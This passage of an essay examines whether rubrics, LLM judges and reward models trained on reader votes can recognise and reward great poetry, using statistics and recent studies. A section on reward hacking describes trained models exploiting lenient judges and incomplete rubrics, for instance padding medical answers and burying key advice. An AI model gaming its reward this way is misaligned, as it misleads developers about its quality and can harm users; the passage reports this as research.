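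On Kant's account, a rubric can assess part of what makes a poem good. He says that poetry needs correct and rich language, prosody and metre, and he complains about writers who think that art thrives without any restraint. A rubric may be able to assess more than this, since *A New Look at Kant's Genius* argues that he gives two incompatible accounts of genius. In one, genius supplies only the material, and giving it form takes a trained talent, which might be easier to assess by rules.

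His argument about taste is weaker against a modern rubric than Cowen's summary suggests. Even if he is right that no list of features can prove a poem beautiful, a list might still predict which poems people of taste will find beautiful, which is all a developer needs. His argument about genius is more damaging, because predictions based on past works are least reliable for a work that breaks with them, as some of the 10s do.

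### Picking the highest-scoring poem

Even a rubric with none of these special faults has trouble finding the best poem. Suppose a model writes 1,000 poems, that rubric score and true quality both follow bell curves, and that the two are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.7. That would be impressive, since two experts' totals on the Torrance tests correlated about as well with each other. The best of 1,000 poems is, on average, about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean in quality. The poem with the highest *score* is also about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, but in score. Its expected quality is

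0.7 × 3.24 ≈ 2.3 standard deviations above the mean

The poem that the rubric scores highest gets its score partly from quality and partly from happening to have features the rubric overvalues. If the poems average 6 on Cowen's scale, with a standard deviation of 1, the rubric's choice will average about 8.3 and the best poem about 9.2. A perfect judge choosing from only about 50 poems would do as well as the rubric. For the rubric's choice to average 9.2, the model would have to write roughly 300,000 poems.

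A ceiling on scores makes this much worse. Suppose the same rubric gives full marks to the top 50 of the 1,000 poems, so the developer has to pick one of them at random. The chosen poem's expected quality is then only about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, or 7.4 on Cowen's scale.

The correlation of 0.7 also applies only to the whole batch. It falls to about 0.37 among the best 10% of the poems and to about 0.29 among the best 1%. This happens because, as with panels of judges, the best poems differ much less in quality while the errors stay as large. Good agreement with experts on a broad sample is therefore weak evidence that a rubric is accurate for the best poems. Ceilings and outdated criteria would reduce the correlation further, because they affect the best poems most.

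### Repairing the rubric

One reply is that rubric writers can draw criteria from great examples and keep revising them. Zhang and colleagues had a model compare the two highest-scoring answers to a request, write criteria that distinguished them, rescore all the answers and repeat. In one medical case, two excellent answers tied until the model added a criterion about urgent brain imaging, which only one of them met. Comparing four pairs of excellent answers for each request raised the rubric's accuracy on strong answers from 40.3% to 49.2%. A poet could do the same by comparing Elizabeth Bishop's "One Art" with a competent poem in the same form and writing down what the other poem lacks.

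Adding criteria this way deals directly with ceilings, because each new criterion separates two works that used to tie. It also supplies some of the missing qualities, though the plateau at 66.8% on the Reddit stories suggests that additions eventually stop helping. If a poem changes the criteria, the rubric's author can't account for it until she has read it and recognised it as great. The new criteria may also describe one masterpiece too closely. A rubric based on "One Art", for example, might reward poems for listing lost objects.

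Another reply is to let a judge see the criteria but give one overall verdict. Gunjal and colleagues found that this gave better results than the weighted sum, although they tested it on medical and scientific questions. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how to grade legal answers, suggests adding a limited overall mark or a pairwise comparison to the rubric for qualities such as persuasiveness, but says that such hybrids still need testing.

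An overall verdict is the most natural answer to the problem of combinations, because the judge can respond to Bishop's tone and her losses together. She can also break ties and credit a quality that nobody listed. If a poem changes the criteria, she must be willing to overrule them. Second Voice cites the philosopher Stanley Cavell for the view that criteria fail when we meet something truly new, and that we must then take responsibility for a judgement we can't fully justify. A developer who relies on such a judge is again relying on Altman's claim that someone can recognise a 10.

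The most modest reply is that a rubric only has to rank poems well and needn't define greatness. A missing quality does no harm if it usually accompanies the listed ones. Perhaps most poets who can write a 10 also have a good ear and avoid clichés, so a rubric that rewards those things will tend to put their poems near the top. This reply addresses missing qualities, but not ties or criteria that penalize a strength, because in those cases the rubric fails to rank poems well. If a combination of features makes a poem great, the rubric will rank it correctly only if the separate features happen to score well too.

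A rubric that ranks poems well may still be enough to make a shortlist. With a correlation of 0.7, the best of the 1,000 poems typically comes only about twelfth on the rubric, but it is among the top 100 about nine times in ten. A trained judge could read only those 100, with about a 10% risk of missing the best poem. The risk is higher if the best poem breaks the rules, since the rubric is then more likely to rank it outside the top 100.

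Researchers could estimate that risk by writing a rubric using only poems and criticism published before 1850, then scoring a large sample of later nineteenth-century verse that includes Whitman, Dickinson and Hopkins. If the three poets' best work came near the top, that would be good evidence that a rubric can shortlist poems that go on to change the criteria. The researchers would have to avoid using what they know about how taste changed. A current language model could not easily write the rubric for them, because its training data contains a lot of later criticism explaining why these poets are great.

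## Machine judges and training on their scores

Training on a rubric takes a great many verdicts. In the small-model experiments in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), each training run took 300 steps, and at every step the model answered 64 requests eight times each, for a total of 153,600 texts. If these were poems and a poet spent two minutes judging each, one run would take 5,120 hours and cost $768,000 at the $150 an hour that Mercor was paying. The medical rubrics examined in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* have about 26 criteria each, and checking that many criteria separately for every text would take about four million verdicts.

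She couldn't score the texts in advance either, because they don't exist until training produces them, and each step has to wait for the scores from the one before. So developers usually have a language model do the scoring, known as an LLM judge.

### The training loop

In a common method called group relative policy optimization, an algorithm compares the judge's scores for a group of texts that the model wrote in response to the same request:

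advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

The algorithm then adjusts the model to make the word choices in texts with a positive advantage slightly more likely and those in texts with a negative advantage slightly less likely.

Suppose a group contains four poems. The coat poem from the previous section and two others scored 1.0, and the shed poem scored 0.8. The average is 0.95 and the standard deviation is about 0.087. The coat poem's advantage is +0.58 and the shed poem's is −1.73, so training pushes the model away from the shed poem three times as hard as towards the coat poem. After enough similar groups, the model will rarely repeat a line, whether or not the repetition is good.

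Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences. If the shed poem had scored 0.98, its advantage would still have been −1.73. So when the poems in a group are about equally good, a trivial or mistaken difference in their scores can have as much influence as a large and genuine one. If all the scores are equal, the model learns nothing from that group. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested a variant in which an answer earned points only if it met the entire rubric, and about two-thirds of the groups ended in ties.

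Training also can't favour a poem that the model never writes. If one poem in 10,000 is a 10, a run of 153,600 poems will contain about 15 of them, most of them each in a group with seven lesser poems. The judge has to score those 15 above the other poems in their groups. Whenever it scores a 10 below the group's average, training makes poems like it rarer.

### How well LLM judges match people

Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, compared people's ratings of short stories with those of an LLM judge. They took 100 human stories from WritingPrompts, a public collection, and had five models write another 100. Neither the people nor the judge knew where a story came from. Both rated it on 11 qualities, on a scale with a maximum of 5. These are the averages for five of the qualities:

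| Quality | People, human stories | People, model stories | LLM judge, human stories | LLM judge, model stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |

People saw little difference between the two sets and rated the model stories clearly higher only for elaboration and authenticity. The LLM judge rated the model stories higher on all 11 qualities and gave every model story a perfect 5 for creativity. Because those creativity scores were all tied, a developer could not have used them to pick the best model story or to reward better stories in training.

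The judge did better at ranking the human stories, but not by much. The correlation between its rankings and people's was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. Human ratings are noisy, which would lower all three correlations, but noise alone is unlikely to explain why the correlation was so much lower for surprise than for elaboration. The judge also tended to give lower originality scores to stories whose wording it found harder to predict. That may partly reflect its preference for model-written stories, which are probably more predictable. Even so, a developer who used this judge to reward originality might get more predictable stories.

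Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, tested model judges on 200 short Persian literary texts, which are closer to verse and often only a sentence long. One reads, in translation, "Your memory is the flag of peace, amidst the riot of all these thoughts". Five people and seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated every text. For human-written texts, the average correlation between a model's ratings and people's was 0.40 for originality, 0.20 for emotion and 0.07 for attractiveness, which covered aesthetic appeal. The models therefore did worst on one of the qualities that a judge of poetry most needs to recognise. Showing a model examples that people had already rated didn't help, and neither voting nor debate among several models helped consistently.

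Machine judges can be unreliable even on poems in a strict form. In *Capabilities and Evaluation Biases of Large Language Models in Classical Chinese Poetry*, Ma, Yao and Haensch (2025) had six small open models write about 15,000 poems in the style of the Tang dynasty, whose regulated verse has fixed tonal patterns. Each model then scored the poems of all six for prosody, theme, emotion, imagery and language. Experts in classical Chinese literature rated 150 poems by the three models that the others had scored highest. The models had overrated poems that used the right vocabulary but broke the metrical rules. Ma and colleagues call this an echo chamber, because models with similar standards for how a Tang poem should sound give each other's imitations high scores.

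Only one expert rated each poem, so the study can't show how far the experts would have agreed. Much stronger models now exist, and a developer could fix the metrical problem by checking the tones with an ordinary program. The study also found that the models' poems did not link willows with sadness, although the willow is a standard emblem of parting in Chinese poetry. That gap would be harder to fix, because a judge that misses such a link can't reward a poem that uses it well.

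*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents the largest of these tests, WritingPreferenceBench. It contains 1,800 pairs of texts in English and Chinese, all written by models and screened for errors. Trained annotators scored every text from 0 to 3, and the benchmark includes only pairs in which at least two of three annotators preferred the same text. The typical English pair has one text rated publishable (3) and one rated competent but predictable (2). Fourteen LLM judges chose the annotators' preferred text 53.9% of the time on average, barely better than guessing.

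That average hides large differences between judges. Doubao-1.5-Pro was right on 68.7% of the English pairs, while OpenAI's o3 was right on only 42.0% of the 600 Chinese pairs. Random guessing would almost never score that low over 600 pairs, so o3 probably consistently favored something the annotators disliked. Reward models mostly did little better, but one that wrote out its reasoning before choosing reached 81.8% in English. Two similar models that also did this reached only 57% and 63%, so the reasoning alone can't explain its success.

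The LLM judges did better on English poetry than on most other genres, averaging about 65% accuracy, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 80%. But nearly all the poetry percentages are multiples of four, which suggests the test used only 25 pairs of poems. Gemini would then have judged 20 of them correctly, and its long-run accuracy could plausibly be from about 60% to 90%. This is modest evidence that a 2025 model could often tell a good machine poem from a dull one. Neither poem in a pair was by a major poet, so the test can't show whether a judge would recognise a 10.

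Newer judges are probably better, though the evidence comes mostly from other fields. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied medical and scientific rubrics and agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. But most of those criteria concern whether an answer contains a particular fact, which takes much less taste to judge than a poem does. Without a rubric, recent models can disagree sharply. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two of them compared scientific answers from a model before and after training. GPT-5.6-luna preferred the earlier answers in 90.3% of pairs, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred them in 1.2%.

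### How training exploits the judge and the rubric

Reward hacking can make a judge less accurate during training than it was on ordinary texts. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes two forms. In one, the judge gives credit for a criterion that the text does not meet. In the other, the judge applies the rubric correctly, but the rubric is incomplete.

Its experiments measured the first by training a small model on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and having the three stronger models check the results. Early in training, all three rejected 39% of the points the model had newly gained, and by the end they rejected 65%. With a better judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. They passed answers that met half of a two-part criterion, counted implied points as stated, or accepted answers because they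 were on the right topic.

Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, tested this more directly. They took 1,000 medical answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met it. GPT-4o-mini still gave 82.0% of the credits it had given to the intact answers, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini gave 69.8%. In one example, the rubric required asking where the patient lived. The answer contained only a remark that guidelines vary by region, but the judge still gave it credit.

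This would probably be a worse problem for poetry. A medical judge shouldn't accept an implied question in place of a real one, but a judge of poems has to accept implication, because a poem can't meet a criterion such as "conveys grief without naming it" any other way. A judge that tends to find things that aren't there could find unstated grief in almost any poem about an empty chair, and nobody could refute it by pointing to a missing sentence, as Fan and Yoon could with the patient's location.

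The second form appears even when the judge is good. In the medical run with the better judge, the three stronger models chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubric, but the untrained model's on 78.4% when they compared the answers without it. Training had made the answers more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate.

The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly rewarded including something, such as a fact or a warning. Those criteria carried about 90% of the weight, while criteria for avoiding something carried only about 9%. During training, the share of "include" criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid" criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* notes that this is only a correlation. The imbalance is hard to correct, because a rubric's author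 can list what an answer should contain but can't list every way it might go wrong. Similarly, a rubric for poems can reward a fresh simile, but its author is unlikely to think of forbidding laundry folded like a treaty, which Pollitt objected to only after she had read it.

### Why writing improved when medical answers got worse

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that training on rubrics improved a small model's writing, according to model judges. The paper trained separate copies of Qwen3-4B on rubrics for four kinds of task, then had DeepSeek-V4-Pro judge how appropriate the responses were. The score rose by 16.0 points for writing but fell by 28.9 for medicine, 11.2 for science and 7.1 for dialogue. Two models that compared the written pieces without a rubric also preferred the trained version almost every time.

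The paper attributes the medical failure to scoring by weighted sum, which lets a model miss the one decision that matters and make up the points with easy extras. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and failed both criteria physicians had written for the case, one of which was that advice to seek care should not be buried in text. In a test before any training, adding the name of a relevant item to a medical answer raised its score by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

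Naming an item didn't detectably raise scores under the writing rubrics, but adding material that nobody had asked for did. The writing improved anyway, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* leaves open why. It suggests that a model may work new material into a story or essay but tack extra advice onto the end of a medical answer. That might not carry over to a short poem, where one unnecessary image can do a lot of damage.

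The gain in writing is evidence that training on rubrics doesn't always make a text worse, but it is only weak evidence that rubrics can lead a model to great writing, because the model began so low. On a separate creative-writing benchmark, rubric training raised the model's score from 27.9 to 35.0, while training it to imitate a set of good responses raised it to 35.5. With a larger model, imitation reached 43.8 and rubric training 38.9. Much of what the model learned from the rubric may therefore have been ordinary competence, which a model can also learn by imitating better writers.

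The proposed repair groups criteria, and a text earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group and avoids a stated failure. This raised the creative-writing scores to 37.7 for the smaller model and 43.1 for the larger. Grouping might help with poems whose qualities matter only in combination, such as the breezy tone and growing losses in "One Art", but the rubric's author would still have to know in advance which qualities belong together.

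### Errors among the best texts

Zhang and colleagues argue that what matters most in training is whether the score ranks the *best* texts correctly. They start from a standard result about training that raises the score but penalises the model for moving far from its original behaviour. The ideal outcome of such training is

new probability of a text ∝ old probability × e^(score / β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and a larger β means a stronger penalty. Because the score is in the exponent, the highest-scoring texts gain enormously. Suppose the scores of the model's texts are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1. The top-scoring tenth of the texts, which made up 10% of the model's output before training, makes up about 63% afterwards. The bottom half shrinks to less than 1%.

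Misranking two bad poems therefore hardly matters, because the trained model will seldom write either, but misranking the best poems affects most of what it writes. If a judge ranks the bottom nine-tenths of poems perfectly but reverses the order of the top tenth, it puts the worst poems of that top tenth first. As the penalty weakens, the model increasingly writes those poems, and its finest poems become rarer than its merely good ones. This is close to what Cowen feared, since a judge that is reliable up to an 8 but prefers 8s to 10s would train the model away from writing 10s.

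Altman can also take some encouragement from the argument. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if a judge ranks only the top 10% of texts correctly, moderate training is still nearly as effective as it would be with a perfect judge. A developer could then use a judge that misranks ordinary poems, provided it recognised the best ones. But the calculation assumes that two equally good texts always receive the same score, and no judge of poetry is that consistent.

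To test the idea, they trained a small model on general, medical and financial requests, using rubrics refined with excellent answers. On general requests, the model's answers beat those of a fixed rival 39.7% of the time, against 31.3% with the original rubrics. On medical requests, the figures were 34.4% and 21.7%. In longer runs, models trained on the original rubrics peaked early and then quickly got worse, while the refined rubrics delayed the decline. Refining the rubrics with excellent answers also worked better than refining them with fairly good ones.

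GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged these comparisons. Zhang and colleagues chose this setup so that a difference in taste between the rubric writer and the judge wouldn't affect the results. The experiment therefore shows that a better rubric can bring a model closer to what GPT-4.1 prefers. To train a model to write 10s in the same way, a developer would need a human or machine judge that reliably prefers 10s, and a supply of excellent examples. Stronger models could provide the examples for a small model, but the strongest models would probably need human poems.

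### Two attempts to train better writers

Zhao, Zu and colleagues (2026), in *Writer-R1*, built a separate rubric for each writing request. In a process they call mining a rubric, a model proposed 15 to 20 qualities of a good response, merged overlapping ones until 5 to 8 remained, and then described what each level of success would look like. They also gave the writing model the judge's rubric before it began writing.

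In the first stage of training, a larger model wrote five responses to each of about 15,000 requests, and the small model learned to imitate the one that scored highest on the rubric. In the second stage, the small model went through the training loop on about 4,000 more requests. On WritingBench, a benchmark scored by a model, the smaller of the paper's two writing models rose from 0.681 to 0.863 overall, and from 0.64 to 0.84 in literature and art. When a model wrote the rubrics in a single pass, the overall score reached only 0.766. The loop accounted for 0.047 of the 0.182 overall gain, and the rest came from imitating selected responses and from seeing the rubric.

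Zhao and colleagues also had four experts score the responses without knowing which model had written each one. The smaller model's score rose from 0.546 to 0.708 after training, and the larger one's from 0.592 to 0.741. These gains are nearly as large as those on the benchmark, so the improvement isn't limited to the LLM judges' scores. But the experts used the same criteria and scoring rules as the LLM judges, so they confirmed only that the trained models were better at meeting written criteria. They might not have preferred the same responses without a rubric. Most of WritingBench also consists of practical writing, such as business and legal documents.

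Training can't reward what a model never writes. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem in *RISE-RL* by giving their model hints. After the model wrote a group of responses, they identified the important criteria it kept missing, added up to five of them to the request, and had it try again. They kept the new responses that scored above the average of the unaided ones, and trained the model to produce such responses without the hints. Later in training, they stopped giving hints.

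With a model of 14 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), the method scored 70.96 on a creative-writing benchmark. That was 6.0 points above both the untrained model and standard rubric training, so standard training had barely changed the score. Hou and colleagues also compared sets of six responses to the same prompt from a smaller model. Their method increased the diversity of its responses by 5.8%, while standard rubric training made its writing less coherent and weakened its style. Language models supplied all these scores. Hints might help a model find a kind of poem it seldom writes, but only if the rubric already describes what is good about that kind of poem.

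Diversity also affects best-of-n selection. Suppose again that an untrained model's poems average 6 on Cowen's scale, with a standard deviation of 1, and that training raises the average to 7 but halves the standard deviation. Assuming bell curves and a perfect selector, these are the average scores of the best draft:

| Drafts | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
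| 100 | 8.5 | 8.3 |
| 10,000 | 9.9 | 8.9 |

The trained model is the better choice for someone who wants a single poem, but a reader willing to go through a hundred to find the best one should prefer the untrained model. None of the experiments described here tested whether training makes a model's best poems worse. The benchmark scores are averages over single responses, so the training in this example would clearly raise them.

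## The preferences of many readers as a target

Foody's alternative to rubrics was to have people with taste choose between pairs of responses. But training needs one score per poem, so a developer has to combine many people's choices into that score.

### From votes to a score

The usual method uses the formula for pairwise comparison given earlier, known as the Bradley–Terry model after the statisticians who published it in 1952. With a and b as the scores of poems A and B, another way to write it is

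P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

Suppose 100 readers compare A with B, and 73 choose A. The score gap that best fits this result is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(73/27), or about 1. If B beats a third poem, C, by the same margin, C's score is another point lower, and the model predicts that A will beat C 88% of the time. But suppose readers choose A over C only 73% of the time. No three scores can fit all these results, so a program finds the scores that make the whole set of votes most probable. Here it would put the poems about 0.68 apart, which predicts 66% for each neighbouring pair and 80% for A against C, compared with the 73% observed for all three pairs.

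This method gives scores only to poems that people have compared, and training produces new poems all the time. So the developer takes a language model, makes it output a single number, and shows it the pairs. For each pair, the penalty is

−ln P(chosen poem beats rejected poem)

The penalty is 0.31 if the model scores the chosen poem one point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores it one point below. An algorithm adjusts the model to reduce the average penalty, producing a reward model that can score any poem. Adding ten points to every score would leave the penalties unchanged, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, treats a reward model as a proxy that developers should test on comparisons it hasn't seen.

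The reward model receives the two poems and the winner, but usually not the voter's identity, so it has to fit all voters' choices with one score per poem.

### A poem that divides its readers

Suppose 40% of readers rate poem A a 10 and the rest rate it a 5, while everyone rates poem B a 6. A has the higher average, 7 to 6. But if each reader chooses the poem she rated higher, B wins 60% of the comparisons. B's learned score is then ln(60/40) ≈ 0.41 points higher than A's, so training favours poems like B.

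The votes record which poem each reader preferred but not by how much. A's admirers prefer it by four points and everyone else prefers B by one, yet each vote counts the same. Very different opinions of A would produce identical votes:

| A's score from 40% of readers | A's score from the other 60% | A's average | A's share of votes against B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 7.0 | 40% |
| 7 | 5 | 5.8 | 40% |
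| 7 | 0 | 2.8 | 40% |

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that no method can always recover the order of the average scores from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

The example assumes that readers always choose the poem they prefer. Suppose a reader who prefers a poem by one point chooses it 73% of the time, and one who prefers it by four points chooses it 98% of the time. A then wins about 55% of the votes, because readers who slightly prefer B sometimes choose A. The votes now partly reflect how strongly readers feel, but they still contain little information about how strongly A's admirers feel. If the admirers scored A at 100 instead of 10, its share of the votes would rise by less than one percentage point.

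Siththaranjan and colleagues also worked out what the learned scores do measure when readers differ. With enough votes on randomly chosen pairs, the scores rank poems by *Borda count*, a voting rule from the eighteenth century. A poem's Borda count is its average share of wins against the other poems in the pool. Its rank can therefore depend on which other poems readers happen to compare. Here a third poem, C, joins the first two:

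| Poem | Score from 40% of readers | Score from the other 60% | Average share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | 70% |
| B | 6 | 6 | 60% |
| C | 8 | 4 | 20% |

B still beats A with 60% of the votes and beats C by the same margin, but A now ranks first under Borda count because everybody prefers it to C. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that Borda count can fail to rank first an option that beats every other one head to head.

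In this pool, the rule happens to help the divisive poem. But suppose 100 competent poems replace C, and every reader scores them between 5 and 6 and ranks them in the same order. A wins only 40% of its comparisons with each of them, so it ranks below about 60 poems, none of which averages as much as 6. A model that reliably writes competent verse will produce a pool much like this second one. A divisive poem does better among bad poems, because even readers who dislike it prefer it to the bad ones.

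Borda count also gives little credit for greatness. A poem's score is equivalent to the average percentage of the pool that readers would rank below it. Suppose a reader's scores follow a bell curve with an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 1. She ranks about 97.7% of the pool below a poem she scores an 8 and almost 100% below a 10, a difference of 2.3 percentage points. The difference between a 5.5 and a 6.5 is 38 points. A developer who trains on such votes will therefore gain far more by making a mediocre poem slightly better liked than by turning a very good poem into a great one.

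Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if readers disagree to the same extent and in the same way about every poem, the learned scores rank poems in the same order as the averages do. The harm comes when some poems divide readers more than others. Ignoring how strongly readers feel can also help, since it keeps a few fanatics from deciding the result.

Voters can manipulate a Borda count, however. If the 60% who prefer B in the three-poem example falsely vote for C over A, A's average share of wins falls to 40% and B comes first. Critics from a rival school of poetry would have a reason to vote this way against the strongest poem they oppose.

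### Learning from Reddit votes

The largest efforts to learn literary preferences from readers use short stories. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) uses stories from a Reddit forum where people write in response to a prompt and others vote on the results. The test set has 2,480 pairs of stories, and a separate training set has 43,827. In each pair, the story with more upvotes counts as the correct choice.

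Votes depend on more than quality, so Fein and colleagues filtered the pairs of stories. The winner had to have at least 25% more upvotes despite being posted later, which ruled out an advantage from longer exposure. They also removed pairs until the longer story won as often as it lost. Without that step, a reward model mostly learned to score longer stories higher. Their best reward models chose the more popular story 78% of the time, compared with 73% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model without special training.

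GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o then wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and 46 crowd workers compared the stories that a reward model had ranked best and worst. The workers preferred the top-ranked story 57% of the time and the bottom-ranked one 41%. This is a weak result, because the best and worst of 64 should be the easiest pair to tell apart, though the stories may not have differed much in quality. Claude did no better than chance at predicting these workers' choices.

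Fein and colleagues read 50 of the Reddit pairs and found that the winners often had a twist or a clever joke. In one, a tyrant queen wins over her opponents with absurd politeness. They acknowledge that Reddit's users are disproportionately male and educated, and that people upvote partly for social reasons. A reward model trained on these votes has learned what entertains that forum, so it is better suited to judging stories posted there than elegies.

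### Learning from professional writers

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, used the judgement of professional writers instead. The writers had edited 1,282 paragraphs produced by language models, cutting clichés and needless explanation, and scored each paragraph from 1 to 10 before and after editing. Chakrabarty and colleagues trained a reward model on 1,000 of these examples to score paragraphs and to prefer the edited versions.

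To test it, they assembled the Writing Quality Benchmark, with 4,729 judgements from five sources. "Correct" means something different in each part:

| Source | Judgements | The "correct" text is the one that | Reward model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art or Artifice | 144 | most of three experts ranked higher | 80.6% |
| LAMP | 1,206 | most of three professional writers ranked higher | 72.6% |
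| Style Mimic | 300 | an award-winning author wrote, not an MFA student imitating that author | 67.3% |
| Synthetic Mirror | 1,120 | a *New Yorker* author wrote, not a model | 99.8% |
| LM Arena | 1,959 | a member of the public voted for | 51.0% |

The reported overall accuracy, 74.3%, is the average of the five percentages. If every judgement counted equally, it would be about 70%.

The near-perfect result on Synthetic Mirror is weak evidence of skill at judging quality, because a commercial AI detector scored 100% on it just by spotting the machine's text. GPT-4o scored 7.5% because it nearly always chose the machine's version. In one pair, a model praised a machine-written paragraph as more streamlined than one by the Nobel laureate Annie Ernaux.

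Style Mimic comes closest to testing whether a judge can tell very good writing from the best, since people wrote both texts in each pair. Nobody judged the pairs. Chakrabarty and colleagues instead assumed that the eminent author's paragraph was better. Their reward model picked that paragraph about two-thirds of the time. OpenAI's o1 did slightly better without special training, but the published originals may have been in its training data.

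In another experiment, they explicitly defined the top of the scale. They gave a 10 to each of 100 paragraphs by five award-winning authors and a 7.5 to each of 80 by MFA students who had published in prestigious magazines, then retrained the reward model. It then gave 50 paragraphs by award-winning authors a median of 8.9 and the MFA students' imitations an only slightly lower median of 8.6. Perhaps the imitations were nearly as good, or perhaps the reward model could recognise polish but not what sets the best writers apart.

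The reward model was more useful for improving drafts. Nine professional writers ranked a model's first draft, a random edit of it and whichever of 20 edits the reward model scored highest. They liked the highest-scoring edit best overall and agreed with the reward model on 66% of comparisons. An individual writer agreed with it only 55% of the time when the two texts' scores were within half a point, but 80% when they were more than three points apart. One would expect this pattern from a judge that can reject weak writing but can't rank strong writing.

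### What the newer reward models learn

Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *StoryAlign*, set a harder test, in which a reward model must pick the best of four stories. Random guessing would score 25%. The best existing model, GPT-4o, scored 66.3%, and Xia and colleagues trained their own, which scored 75.0%. The reward model from *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* scored 24.0%.

That failure partly reflects different material, since the reward model had trained only on paragraphs. But the two tests also differ in whose taste they measure. In *StoryAlign*, four language models usually chose the best story and people checked their choice. People ranked the stories themselves only when the models strongly disagreed. A reward model that has learned to give typical machine prose low scores may well disagree with those models' choices.

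Xia and colleagues' training data also comes only partly from readers. About 6,000 of its 100,000 pairs use readership figures from a Chinese literary site. Another 30,000 match a human story with a version that a model deliberately damaged, for example by changing the ending. More than half apparently consist of two machine-written stories, and a language model chose between them. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) likewise relied largely on votes by models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, and kept only the pairs on which they mostly agreed.

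Researchers still use the earlier data. *EnGRICH* (October 2026) used *LitBench* and the publicly voted part of the Writing Quality Benchmark to test a reward model trained with people's written critiques. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (October 2026) used a model trained on Reddit votes as a stand-in for readers, but cautioned that a higher score from this model does not show that people would prefer the new stories.

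Few of these tests include poetry, but *WritingPreferenceBench*, the set of machine-written pairs judged by trained annotators, does. *Beyond Correctness* reports that four standard reward models averaged 50% on the benchmark's English poems, no better than guessing. A reward model that reasoned in writing before choosing scored 92%, or probably 23 of 25 pairs. In *LitBench*, however, training a reward model to reason first lowered its accuracy to 72%. Written reasoning may help more in predicting the choices of trained annotators than those of a crowd, but 25 pairs of poems are too few to be sure.

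### Sameness and disagreement

If every developer trains on pooled preferences, models might converge on the same safe choices. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 real requests with no single right answer and studied more than 70 models. For 100 of these requests, they had each model answer 50 times and used a program to measure how similar the answers were, with 1 meaning identical. A model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Different models also gave similar answers. When asked for a metaphor about time, they mostly compared it to a river or a weaver.

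In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute much of this. They found that 20% to 32% of answers with different ideas also passed the 0.8 mark because they responded to the same prompt. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and changing the prompt increased variety. But they also found a river in 80.5% of 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models. Nobody has compared this with a matched group of people. Many people would probably also say that time is a river, but a poet would want to avoid the image even if they did.

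Jiang and colleagues don't establish that preference training causes the sameness. Another of their main findings is more relevant to divisive poems. They collected 31,250 human judgements of models' answers, with 25 people judging each item, and compared the averages with the judgements of reward models and LLM judges. The reward models and LLM judges matched people less well when people disagreed with one another, and also when the answers were about equally good.

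Part of this is probably statistical, since any correlation falls when answers differ little in quality, as it does among the best poems in a batch. Even so, a reward model is least informative about the cases that matter most here. Schaeffer and colleagues' criticisms concern sameness and do not affect this finding.

Most datasets have too few readers per text to reveal disagreement among them. Some, including *WritingPreferenceBench* and the one in *Rewarding Creativity*, also leave out pairs of texts on which the judges disagree too much. This removes noise, but it can also keep a poem that half the judges love out of the training data.

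### Leaderboards

The best-known public ranking of language models uses the same kind of vote. On LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and chooses one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) explains that the site computes its ranking with a Bradley–Terry model, which accounts for the opponents' strength, because a simple count of wins would let a model rise by facing weak opponents.

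*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 60% of users rank six models from *a* to *f* and the other 40% rank them in reverse. A Bradley–Terry leaderboard puts *a*, *b* and *c* at the top, so users in the 40% group who try only those three will find only models they dislike. The paper then constructs a second population with the same vote totals, in which everyone's favourite is among the top three. Both populations produce the same Bradley–Terry scores, so the scores can't be used to distinguish them.

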